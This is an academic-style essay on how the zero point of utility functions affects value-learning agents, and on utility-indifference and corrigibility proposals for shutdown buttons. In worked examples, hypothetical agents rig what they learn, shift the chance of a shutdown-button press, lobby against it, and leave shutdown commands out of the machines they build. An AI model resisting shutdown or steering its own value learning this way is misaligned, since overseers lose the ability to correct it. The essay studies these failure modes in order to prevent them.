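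These results show that a reward model's constants can track how annotators rate answers to different prompts. But those ratings have their own zero point, and a model trained on them will also learn any shift in how generously people rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a related warning that optimising for preferences amounts to measuring welfare only with further assumptions about what the learned reward means.

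### Bets on events that the bettor can influence

Decision theorists met the same problem when studying bets. How much someone values money may depend on the state of the world, such as whether they are healthy or ill. This is called *state-dependent utility*. If we add a separate constant $c_s$ to the utilities in each state $s$, which has probability $\pi(s)$, the expected utility of every bet changes by the same $\sum_s \pi(s)\,c_s$. Choices between bets therefore can't reveal the constants as long as the probabilities are fixed. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) points out that this is a serious gap when the utility of a treatment depends on what would have happened without it. Evaluating a treatment policy then requires comparing people in different states, and choices within each state don't show how to compare them.

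If the bettor can change the probabilities, what the constants add depends on what the bettor does, so the constants can affect the bettor's choices. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the term they also use when insured homeowners become careless about fire. The economist Jacques Drèze studied it from 1961 onwards as a way to identify people's beliefs and utilities. Drèze's *Espérance morale avec risque moral* relaxes the standard assumption that the timing of a coin toss between two bets doesn't matter. A bettor without influence doesn't care whether the toss comes before or after the event being bet on, but a bettor with influence wants it to come first, to know which outcome to try to bring about.

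*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager who can lobby a colleague about an employee's promotion and so set its probability anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. To see how choices can reveal a constant, suppose the manager values each dollar at 1 and gets an extra $c$ of utility if the employee is promoted, with $c$ between 0 and 100. The manager can choose between a sure payment and a bet that pays $100 if the employee isn't promoted.

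- With the sure payment $y$, the manager will lobby for the promotion, for an expected utility of $y + 0.75c$.
- With the bet, the manager will lobby against it, for an expected utility of $75 + 0.25c$.

The two are equally good when $y = 75 - c/2$. A manager who doesn't care about the promotion will accept $75 instead of the bet, and one with $c = 40$ will accept $55. An observer who knows how much influence the manager has can work out $c$ from this amount, without seeing any lobbying. If the probability were fixed at 1/2, the amount would be $50 for every $c$.

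Getting the constant wrong can cost an employer money. An employer who thinks this manager cares only about money might offer to pay $30 if the promotion doesn't happen. With $c = 40$, the manager will accept the offer and still lobby for the promotion. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows that an incentive contract can backfire when its designer attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to the other party.

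Even influence over every state may not reveal every constant. Baccelli quotes a claim by Drèze and Aldo Rustichini that such influence identifies the "units and origins of the utilities", and gives a counterexample with three states. The agent can change all three probabilities, but those of the first and third states are always equal. Baccelli uses the example to show that the agent's beliefs and the units of utility remain ambiguous, and the same is true of the zeros. With probabilities $p$, $1-2p$ and $p$, the constants contribute

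$$p\,(c_1 + c_3) + (1-2p)\,c_2 .$$

Raising $c_1$ by 5 and lowering $c_3$ by 5 makes no difference for any $p$. To reveal all the differences between the constants, the agent must be able to produce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

The manager example also assumes that lobbying is not unpleasant in itself. If lobbying against a promotion is more unpleasant than lobbying for one, the manager will accept a smaller sure payment, and the observer will mistake the unpleasantness for a larger $c$. Edi Karni's approach allows for actions that are unpleasant in themselves, but it requires the observer to see those actions. Baccelli argues in an earlier paper, *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, that any complete solution needs evidence about preferences other than choices.

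The expert's actions in one environment left a constant undetermined for each starting state, but a second environment can also narrow this down. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, a set of numbers $\Phi$ that has no effect on the expert's actions in one environment will usually affect them in another where the same actions lead to different states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that two sufficiently different environments leave only one constant undetermined.

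### The zeros an agent uses

Even if we overcome these difficulties and learn every difference between the zeros that an agent acts on, we still don't know whether those differences are the right ones. By watching what the child in the career example gives up to hear "banker", we can recover the nine-point gap that the designer wrote into the two functions, but we don't learn whether the designer had a good reason for it.

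People are a better source than the child, because a person may have thought about which life would be better. But someone who refuses a drug that would give them a new craving shows only how they compare the two lives now. They might compare them differently after taking the drug, and we would need a reason to trust one judgement over the other.

### Is a satisfied new desire a gain?

Philosophers have argued about the right zero more directly, by asking whether it is good to create a desire and then satisfy it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that someone offers to addict you to a drug and supply it for life. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, which you could satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. If satisfied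 desires add to the value of a life, the addiction would improve your life. Parfit expected most people to reject that conclusion.

One view places the zero at having no desire. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow works through sums in which a satisfied desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare and a frustrated one subtracts it. A craving of intensity 10 is then worth 10 when satisfied and −10 when frustrated.

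*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) argues instead that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. This view, which Fehige calls *antifrustrationism*, places the zero at full satisfaction. In the same units, the craving is worth 0 when satisfied and −20 when frustrated, so the addiction gains you nothing even if the supply never fails.

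The two views differ only by a constant of 10 in the craving's utility function. That constant affects whether one should create the craving, but not what an addict should do to satisfy it, so watching addicts choose between injections can't show which view is right.

Both zeros have awkward consequences. If every satisfied desire adds value, you could improve your life by wanting the sun to rise each morning. Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that such desires are a problem for theories that equate well-being with satisfied desires. On Fehige's view, no satisfied preference can lift a life above 0, so a long and happy life with one small disappointment scores lower than never having lived. An agent using Fehige's zero would also have a reason to remove preferences that are hard to satisfy.

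Parfit discusses a version of the desire theory that avoids choosing a zero for the craving. It counts only *global* preferences, which concern your life as a whole. If you would rather live without the addiction, the addiction makes your life worse, however often you get your injection on time. This version compares both lives using one utility function, so the zero cancels. The difficulty returns if the drug would change your global preferences too, because someone then has to decide whether the old or the new ones count.

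Some changes in values don't raise this problem. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under quite general conditions, refining your values before acting is worthwhile. Their result covers people who make their existing commitments more precise. They distinguish this from transformative experiences that change what a person cares about.

Richard Pettigrew addresses those larger changes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he proposes that you decide by a weighted average of the utilities of your past, present and future selves. If your choice determines which future self will exist, you are comparing one possible self's level of utility with another's, so the selves need a common zero. Neither the absence of desire nor full satisfaction automatically supplies one. We could fix both the zero and the unit by finding two outcomes that each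 matter as much to one self as to any other, perhaps severe pain and a good meal, and giving each outcome the same number in every self's utility function. But two selves can have identical preferences about pain and meals even if neither outcome matters equally to both, so we would have to assume the comparison we were trying to find.

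## Does giving every value hypothesis a common zero solve the problem?

Even if no evidence can determine where the zeros of different utility functions belong, a designer could pick a rule and apply it to all of them. The agent would then no longer prefer a hypothesis just because it was written with larger numbers. The rule could set each function's zero at the highest utility the agent can attain under that function, the lowest, or the utility of some default policy. It could also rescale each function so that the lowest attainable utility is 0 and the highest is 1, which changes the unit as well as the zero.

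Putting the zero at the best result turns utility into regret. If $M_i$ is the best result attainable under $R_i$, a policy is worth

$$-\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\sum_i p_i(h)\,[M_i - R_i(h)],$$

where the bracket is the agent's *regret* under hypothesis $i$, the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done. The highest possible score is 0.

### Where a common zero works

A common zero fully solves the problem for functions that differ only by a constant. When asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, all four conventions make the child's banker and doctor functions identical, so the child asks the father, as it should. The same goes for the agent that gave a person heroin instead of asking first.

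Regret also fixes the agent's refusal to ask in *Cake, or death!*. The essay calls its candidate functions normalised but gives no rule for normalising them. If zero is set at the best achievable result under each hypothesis, an agent that expects to hear "cake" scores 0 if it asks. If it doesn't ask, it produces three deaths. This scores 0 on the death hypothesis and −1 on the cake hypothesis, because it could have made one cake, so its average is −0.5. It therefore asks. Asking a question that settles its values can't lower its score if asking itself carries no penalty, because the agent will then do the best thing and score 0. But it would also score 0 after dictating the answer, so it would have reason to dictate one if that saved even a little effort.

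Setting each function's zero at its worst result doesn't help here. Producing nothing is already worth 0 under both functions, so the agent still prefers producing three deaths to asking the question.

### The four conventions on the grid

The gridworld is a harder test because its two functions differ by more than a constant. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The best attainable result is 9.9 under the banker function and 0.9 under the doctor function, both reached by taking the prize on the first turn. The worst is −1 under either function, after ten turns of wandering. As the default policy, we can use the one Armstrong and colleagues give their comparison agent, which is to go east three times. The agent reaches the mother and then hits the wall, scoring −0.3 under both functions.

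| Convention | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Ask nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions as written | 9.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Zero at the default policy's result | 9.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Zero at the worst result | 10.5 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Zero at the best result | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.737 |

The default-policy zero and the worst-result zero each add the same amount to both functions, so neither changes what the agent does. The best-result zero subtracts 9 more from the banker function than from the doctor function, and the agent now visits the father and becomes a doctor. It chooses the father because he lives closer. Regret here depends only on wasted turns, and getting his answer wastes two, compared with four for the mother's.

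The 0-to-1 scale seems to do better, since it leads the agent to ask the mother, whose answer the experiment treats as correct. We can test whether this advantage comes from the scale itself by changing what the parents will say. Each cell below gives the agent's choice and its score according to the mother's answer.

| Mother's answer, father's answer | As written, or zero at default or worst | Zero at best | Scale from 0 to 1 |
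|---|---|---|---|
| Banker, doctor | Mother, 9.5 | Father, −0.3 | Mother, 9.5 |
| Doctor, banker | Father, −0.3 | Father, −0.3 | Father, −0.3 |
| Both doctor | Nobody, −0.1 | Father, 0.7 | Father, 0.7 |
| Both banker | Father, 9.7 | Father, 9.7 | Father, 9.7 |

When the parents swap answers, the agent on the 0-to-1 scale values the mother's "doctor" at 0.789 and the father's "banker" at 0.982, so it goes to the father. This shows that it was choosing whichever parent would say "banker". When both parents will say "doctor", the scale does make the agent ask, which is an improvement, and the best-result zero has the same effect.

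No other choice of zero and unit would have passed both of the first two rows. An agent that will walk five turns for "banker" when it could have "doctor" in three will also take "banker" in three over "doctor" in five, because both functions penalise walking. The conventions in the table can't adjust to the swap, because they depend only on the results attainable under each function, which the parents' answers don't affect.

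A more sophisticated default policy can respond to the answers, but this makes the problem worse. Suppose the default is to ask the mother and do as she says. If she will say "banker", the default earns 9.5 under the banker function and −0.5 under the doctor function, and these scores become the zero points. Asking her is now worth 0, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope is worth 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the agent asks the father. Because the default leaves almost nothing to gain under the banker function, an agent that counts improvements over the default will try to learn values that the default serves poorly.

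### What the agent steers towards instead

For a riggable process, then, a common zero replaces one preference about what to learn with another. The agent favors the hypothesis it can come closest to satisfying if zero is set at the best result, and the one that offers the largest gain if zero is set at the worst result or at a default.

The hypothesis that nothing matters is an extreme case. It gives every outcome the same utility, so its best and worst results are the same and its regret is always 0. If a hermit in a corner of the grid could persuade the agent of this hypothesis, an agent with the zero at the best result would go to him however many turns it took, because 0 is better than −0.2 and its new values wouldn't count the turns. With the zero at the worst result, the agent would stay away, because visiting the hermit would still be worth 0, while asking the mother is worth 10.5.

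The 0-to-1 scale can't be applied to this hypothesis, because rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining rival utility functions, leaves out functions like this one because no policy can change their expected value. That is right for an agent with fixed credences. But whether to visit the hermit depends on how the number assigned to "nothing matters" compares with the 0.963 for asking the mother, and the scale doesn't assign "nothing matters" a number.

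### Attainable by whom, and when?

The best attainable result also depends on the agent's abilities. If a more capable agent could reach a pile of money worth 20, its best result as a banker would be 19.9. If a designer used that figure for our agent, the value of asking the mother would fall from −0.4 to −10.4. Our agent would then avoid hearing "banker" because it could never be a very good banker. If each agent instead gets a zero suited to its own abilities, two agents with the same candidate values and the same parents may end up with different careers.

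Another problem arises if the agent can act before the zero is computed, because it can then move the zero by changing what is attainable. The gardening robot can do this even with its credences fixed at one half. If we set the zero at the best attainable result under each hypothesis, planting vegetables scores 0 under the vegetable hypothesis and −3 under the flower hypothesis, or −1.5 on average, while planting flowers averages −2. But if the robot throws away the vegetable seeds before we compute the zeros, flowers become the best attainable result under both hypotheses. Planting them then scores 0, although by the original zeros it is still half a point worse on average than planting vegetables.

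Setting zero at the worst result rewards the opposite kind of preparation. If the robot first buys weedkiller that could ruin the bed, an outcome with a utility of −20 under both hypotheses, the average score for planting vegetables rises from 2 to 23.5, even though the robot doesn't intend to use the weedkiller. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises the related concern that scales that depend on the worst outcome may leave an agent open to extortion.

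In both cases, the quantity we subtract depends on what the agent does, so it isn't a constant and even the ordinary rule about constants doesn't apply. The obvious precaution is to compute the zeros once, before the agent acts, and keep them fixed.

Fixed zeros go out of date, however. Suppose the agent on the grid starts with the best-result zeros of 9.9 and 0.9 and then finds the stethoscope behind a door that takes three turns to open. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope now scores −0.5, so the agent instead goes to the mother and becomes a banker, which scores −0.4. Recomputing the doctor's zero as 0.6 would make it choose the father again, but an agent that expects its designers to recompute zeros has a reason to lock doors.

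### What work on moral uncertainty fixes

Philosophers have studied conventions like these to compare moral theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a scale on which theories with the same credence have the same influence on the decision. They reject the 0-to-1 scale because it favours theories that sort almost everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. On the 0-to-1 scale, a single lie is as bad as the ten billion lives of agony. So she mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, and this would hold even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

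They propose to give every theory the same variance instead. One of their arguments represents each theory as a point on a graph. With two options, a theory that gives A a value of −4 and B a value of 1 is the point (−4, 1). Theories that are indifferent between A and B lie on the diagonal and can't influence the choice, and a theory's distance from that line measures its influence. With a fixed number of options, theories are equally far from the line when their values have the same standard deviation, and hence the same variance.

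Adding 100 to both values moves the point parallel to the diagonal, to (96, 101), so its distance from the diagonal doesn't change. This notion of equal say can therefore determine a theory's unit but not its zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no need for it to determine the zero. They mention that one could set each theory's mean to 0 for convenience, and they describe a theory that is indifferent among all options as giving each of them 0, though 17 would work equally well for their purposes. On the grid, however, using 17 instead of 0 would make the agent go straight to the hermit.

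They are entitled to this because they assume in a footnote that the decision-maker's credence in the options is independent of their credence in the theories. An agent that can influence what it learns violates this assumption. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr uses a more general formula, in which the credence in each theory is the agent's credence supposing it performs the act. Carr also follows the tradition that the goodness of options has no privileged zero. But when the act changes the credences, which act the formula ranks highest can depend on the choice of zero.

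Suppose we took up the convenient option anyway, and gave every hypothesis a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Consider a hypothesis that is worth 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, and that a fraction $p$ of the options satisfy. After the adjustment, satisfying it is worth

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,.$$

This is about 1.7 if a quarter of the options satisfy the hypothesis, and 9.9 if one in a hundred does. An agent able to satisfy either hypothesis would much rather learn the one that fewer options satisfy. Giving hypotheses equal influence over a choice between options therefore doesn't make an agent neutral about which values to learn.

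*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) uses a *random dictator* as its reference point. This policy picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and then does what is best according to it. The unit is the gap between this policy's result and the best one. If we also set the zero at this policy's result, using the agent's starting credences, the grid gives 0.92 for asking the mother and 0.6 for asking the father. After the parents swap answers, it gives 0.2 and 0.96, so this agent also asks whichever parent will say "banker". Using the final credences would not help, because once the agent is certain of one hypothesis, the random dictator always follows it, so the gap is zero and the unit is undefined.

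### Rescaling as the agent learns

Another problem raised in this literature is when to compute the scale. A commenter on Armstrong's essay describes someone who is unsure how large the universe is and sets the units of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, by the size they expect. If the universe turns out to be much larger, they will devote nearly all their efforts to that theory, and if it is much smaller, almost none. Armstrong suggested setting the units separately for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then have less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

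Recomputing the scale for each new choice leads to inconsistency. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this in an example with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories.

| Option | Theory R (0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent faces only two options at a time, any such rescaling makes every theory's preference equally strong, so the agent chooses the option favored by the theories with more total credence. It chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to fix the scale once, across all the choices a person might ever face, using the probabilities the person would have before any evidence. They admit that this is much harder to apply.

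Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds a worse consequence. An agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. It will then choose between an option worth 5 by the favoured theory and 1 by the other, and an option worth 4 by both. Planning to follow the favoured theory has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by either theory, while planning to take the second option has a value of 4. Gustafsson's main target is the rule of acting on the theory one finds most credible, but he extends the objection to variance normalisation. If we rescale within each choice, the other theory's difference of 3 counts for no more than the favoured theory's difference of 1, so the favoured theory's higher credence decides the choice and the agent follows the worse plan.

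This agent gives up expected value under every theory it holds, much as the child did, but here the loss comes from changing the units between choices. The zero point doesn't matter in this case because the agent can't influence which argument it hears, so any constant added to a theory's utilities cancels.

### Comparing levels, or bargaining

The riggable agent would need level-comparability between its value hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues leave this out of their book to keep its scope manageable. They allow that a theory might have a natural zero, but treat comparison between theories as a separate matter. They point to work by Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi on theories that are comparable in levels but not in differences.

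Another approach avoids comparing levels. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a version of John Nash's solution, which maximises a product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. They leave open whether this is better than maximising expected value on a suitable common scale. With credences as bargaining weights, the agent maximises

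$$\sum_i p_i \log(U_i - d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the result without agreement. Adding a constant to $U_i$ adds it to $d_i$ too, so the zero cancels even if the agent can influence its credences. But multiplying $U_i$ and $d_i$ by $k$ adds $p_i \log k$, which is harmless only if $p_i$ is the same under every policy. On the grid, with the eastward default policy as the no-agreement result and the original answers, asking the mother brings a gain of 9.8 and asking the father a gain of 1.0. If we multiply the doctor function by 10, the father's gain becomes 10 and the agent goes to him. Bargaining removes the dependence on the zero, and the choice of unit, which a bargainer with fixed credences could safely ignore, now decides what the agent learns.

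## Can the agent be compensated when its values change?

A designer could let the agent's values change and compensate it for the difference, instead of looking for a common scale. Armstrong developed this approach in *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014). The paper starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else offers to give the malaria charity £9 a day in return for the donor switching to Oxfam, the donor can switch and lose nothing, because 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. The donor should refuse any smaller offer and accept any larger one.

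An agent can be compensated for a change in its values. The essay suggests that Gandhi should agree to become a murderer if the compensation equals the difference, judged by his present values, between what he would do if unchanged and what he would do as a murderer. Artificial agents are easier to compensate than people because a designer can add the compensation, called the *compensation term*, directly to their utility. If the term is exactly right, the agent has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about.

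The idea grew out of an earlier proposal for controlling AI systems. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The system would try to seize the detonator unless it was indifferent to whether anyone used it.

### Which expectation to subtract

Suppose an agent maximises $v$ and is about to receive a signal that will switch it to $w$. Let $v \to w$ denote the switch and $v \to v$ the case in which it keeps $v$. To define the second case precisely, Armstrong sends the signal through a random device that blocks it with a tiny probability, such as 1 in $10^{100}$. The agent can then work out what would happen if the signal were blocked, although in practice it always gets through.

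Armstrong's initial formula for the agent's utility after the switch follows the Gandhi example:

$$U \;=\; w \;+\; E(v \mid v \to v) \;-\; E(v \mid v \to w).$$

Together, the last two terms measure how much the agent loses from the change, as judged by its old values. The formula fails if $w$ is $v - 10$. The agent behaves identically under both functions, so the two expectations are equal and cancel, which leaves its utility 10 lower than before. It would give up as much as 10 units of utility to block a change that doesn't affect its behaviour. If $w$ is $v + 10$, it would give up as much as 10 units to obtain the change.

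The payment covers the change in behaviour, but the agent also starts counting its utility on a new scale, and nothing in the formula corrects for that. Armstrong's solution is to subtract the expected value of the new function:

$$U \;=\; w \;+\; E(v \mid v \to v) \;-\; E(w \mid v \to w).$$

At the moment of the switch, the agent expects $w$ to equal $E(w \mid v \to w)$, so those two terms cancel on average. This leaves $E(v \mid v \to v)$, the utility it would have expected if it had kept its old values. If that is 30, the agent expects 30 whether it switches to $v - 10$, $v + 10$ or a quite different utility function. With the initial formula, it would have expected 20 from $v - 10$ and 40 from $v + 10$.

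Any constant added to $w$ raises $w$ and its expectation equally, so it cancels. The unit has no effect either, because multiplying $w$ by 10 multiplies an expected difference of zero by 10. This is an advantage over bargaining, which removed the dependence on the zero point but still let the choice of unit affect what the agent learns. Once the switch has happened, both expectations are fixed numbers, and the agent ranks its options by $w$ alone.

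Armstrong later proved that such an agent acts purely on $v$ before the switch and purely on $w$ after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. The proof requires that the agent's achievable utility is bounded.

### Paying the child

To apply this to the child choosing a career, we have to give the child some values to start with. Suppose they are an equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions, and that asking the mother again carries a penalty of 1 under both.

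| | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the starting mixture | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Value by the function the child learns | 9 | 1 |
| With the initial formula | 9 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 9 | 1 + 5.5 − 5.5 = 1 |
| With the corrected formula | 9 + 4.5 − 9 = 4.5 | 1 + 5.5 − 1 = 5.5 |

The initial formula has no effect here. The child has nothing left to do after hearing the answer, so changing values loses no utility as measured by its old values, and the compensation is zero. With the corrected formula, the child asks the father, because that is better by exactly the penalty. If the penalty falls on asking the father instead, the child asks the mother. The corrected formula works as well with a penalty of 0.1 as with a penalty of 1, whereas a fixed constant had to lie between 8.9 and 9.1 when the penalty was 0.1. Adding 100 to the banker function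 adds 50 to the starting mixture in both columns, so the child's choice stays the same.

Compensation also removes differences in utility level that don't come from an arbitrary choice of zero. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance suggests the right age group two-thirds of the time. Staff check 1% of visitors, correct any mistakes and penalise the robot by 1 for each. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

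If the robot goes by looks, it expects to lose 1/300 in penalties and earn 1/2 from drinks. If it gives everyone a wristband, it expects to lose 1/200 and earn 199/200, so it chooses wristbands. Suppose instead that the robot is compensated when it switches from a door function to a bar function between the two jobs. The compensation cancels whatever it expects to earn at the bar, leaving a loss of 1/300 if it goes by looks and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. The robot therefore goes by looks, as the designer wanted. But if the higher level under one function were a good reason to prefer it, as it might be for a child who really would flourish in banking, compensation would remove that reason too.

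### Why the agent has to compute the payment

A designer might hope to calculate the right compensation in advance. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent follows its normal utility function unless the programmers press the button, which switches it to a function that gives it a fixed utility $c$ for shutting down. They prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if $c$ is too low, and to cause it if $c$ is too high.

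Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to an agent, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent receives compensation $c$ if they do. By giving up 1 point of normal utility, the agent can change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9. Leaving the probability alone is worth $5 + 0.5c$, lowering it is worth $8.1 + 0.1c$, and raising it is worth $0.9 + 0.9c$. The agent leaves it alone only if $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25. Setting $c$ to 10, the utility available without a press, works at first. But if the agent then wins a lottery that makes normal operation worth 50, it again has a reason to make a press less likely.

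*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates a car factory where the public will eventually press a button to stop petrol car production. The agent running the factory gets 2 utility for each petrol car it builds before the press and −2 for each one afterwards. It can build fewer cars for a while and spend the effort on lobbying. The agent lobbies to delay the press if each electric car is worth 1.5 afterwards, lobbies to bring it forward if each is worth 2.5, and doesn't lobby if each is worth 2.

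Someone has to choose that 2 before the factory starts, because if people choose it when they press the button, the agent can try to influence their choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent calculate the balancing number itself when people press the button.

The agent also has to calculate its compensation from the right starting point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that is compensated for shutting down with the utility it would otherwise have expected, calculated after it has already reached the button. Such an agent may still take a route that avoids the button, because the compensation doesn't cover what it loses by going there.

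### Adding a reward function instead of a number

Armstrong and colleagues give a different repair in an appendix. It turns any riggable learning process into an unriggable one by adding a reward function that depends on the history. The designer chooses a default policy and works out the average reward function the agent would expect to learn by following it. Whenever an action would shift that average, the repair adds the missing difference to every function the agent might learn afterwards. If $\bar R(h)$ is the repaired average after history $h$, and $\bar R(ha)$ is the unrepaired average the agent would expect after also taking action $a$ and then following the default, the addition is

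$$T(ha) \;=\; \bar R(h) \;-\; \bar R(ha).$$

$T$ is the difference between two reward functions, so its value can vary from one history to another, and it can therefore change what the agent wants. A compensation term is a single number by the time the agent acts on its new values, so it can't do this.

In the paper's example, action $a$ makes the agent learn $R$ for certain, and action $a'$ gives it an equal chance of learning $R$ or $R'$. The default is $a$, so the average should be $R$. After $a'$ it would be $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$, so the repair adds $\tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R'$. An agent that would have learned $R$ now gets

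$$R + \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R' \;=\; \tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R',$$

and one that would have learned $R'$ gets $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$. The two results average to $R$, so the repaired process is unriggable. But one of them gives $R'$ a negative weight.

In the garden example, let $R$ be the vegetable function and $R'$ the flower function. By default the robot assumes its owner wants vegetables. It can also ask, and the owner is equally likely to say vegetables or flowers.

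| What happens | Repaired function | Plant vegetables | Plant flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't ask | $R$ | 6 | 2 |
| The owner says "vegetables" | $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ | 8.5 | 1 |
| The owner says "flowers" | $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ | 3.5 | 3 |

The robot plants vegetables in every row, even after its owner has asked for flowers. After hearing "vegetables", it would also gain by damaging flowers. If trampling a neighbour's flower bed lowers the flower function by 2 and leaves the vegetable function unchanged, the robot gains 1 by doing it. The repair cancels constants because the weight on the flower function averages zero whether or not the robot asks, but it does so by distorting what the robot learns.

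The career example shows how this repair differs from compensation. If the default is to ask the mother, who will say "banker", the repair adds the banker function minus the doctor function to whatever the child learns from its father, who says "doctor". With either method, the child asks the father and avoids the penalty, but it becomes a banker under the repair and a doctor under compensation.

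### An agent with no wish to learn

Compensation can leave the agent with no reason to ask either parent. The one-step example hides this problem because the child has to ask somebody. On the grid, the agent can also take a prize without asking. If it visits a parent, its compensation is whatever its starting mixture could still have earned from that square. Visiting the father is therefore worth 4.7, visiting the mother 4.5 and asking nobody 4.9. The parents' answers don't affect these values, so the agent takes the money at once under all four beliefs.

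| What the agent believes | Original agent's score by the mother's answer | Compensated agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Independent answers | 2.45 | 4.9 |
| Parents agree | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The compensated agent does well in this table mainly because the money is worth ten times as much as the stethoscope, so taking the money is a good guess. If the parents agreed and the stethoscope were worth 9, an agent that asked the father and acted on his answer would average 9.2, but the compensated agent would still take the money and average 4.9.

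Armstrong intended this, arguing that an agent with a strong desire to improve its values is dangerous because designers can't foresee how it will try to do so. They can instead start with an indifferent agent and add a separate desire to learn, whose strength they control. On the grid, a bonus of 0.3 for hearing any answer would send the agent to its father without making it prefer one answer over another. The bonus would also lead the agent to give up as much as 0.3 for an answer from someone who knows nothing.

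Indifference is also weaker than the conservation law for values. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an indifferent agent that knows it will switch to $w$ tomorrow still acts on $v$ today, whereas an agent that conserved its expected values would already have taken the switch into account. Armstrong agreed that the method only makes the agent indifferent to the change.

Compensation can lead the agent to make odd plans. Suppose the agent can gain 3 units of utility by its present values if it acts now, or 5 if it waits until after its values change. It waits, because its compensation will include the 5 it would have gained had its values stayed the same. But after the change it no longer wants what was worth 5, so it obtains neither gain.

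### Neglecting what the new values will need

An agent that knows it will soon care about flowers may burn the flower bulbs today to save a little fuel. Burning them lowers the flower function and its expectation by the same amount, so the loss cancels and only the fuel affects the agent's choice. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

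Soares and colleagues show that compensation gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. In their example, the agent runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines obey a shutdown command lowers utility by 1 under the normal function, while leaving the command out lowers utility by 50 under the shutdown function. The agent leaves the command out, and would do so however small the first loss and however large the second. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says an agent should want to keep such a button working, and should not want to prevent or cause its use. Compensation addresses only the agent's reasons to prevent or cause its use.

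A later method called *causal indifference* deals with this case. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it, the agent maximises

$$E[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no request})] \;+\; E[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{request})],$$

where $R^N$ is the normal function, $R^S$ is the shutdown function, and "do" means that we imagine setting the request from outside, whatever the agent has done to influence it. The agent plans for both cases and gives each a fixed weight. In the machinery example it pays the 1 to avoid losing 50. A constant added to either function cancels because the weights are fixed, but the unit matters again. If we divide the shutdown function by 100, the 50 becomes 0.5 and the agent leaves the command out. Carey and Everitt add that the method gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

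Holtman reports a design that meets all the requirements Soares and colleagues set, including that the agent preserve its shutdown behaviour in any agents it builds. The revised paper mentions a follow-up describing an agent that meets every requirement but still accepts correction less readily than one would like.

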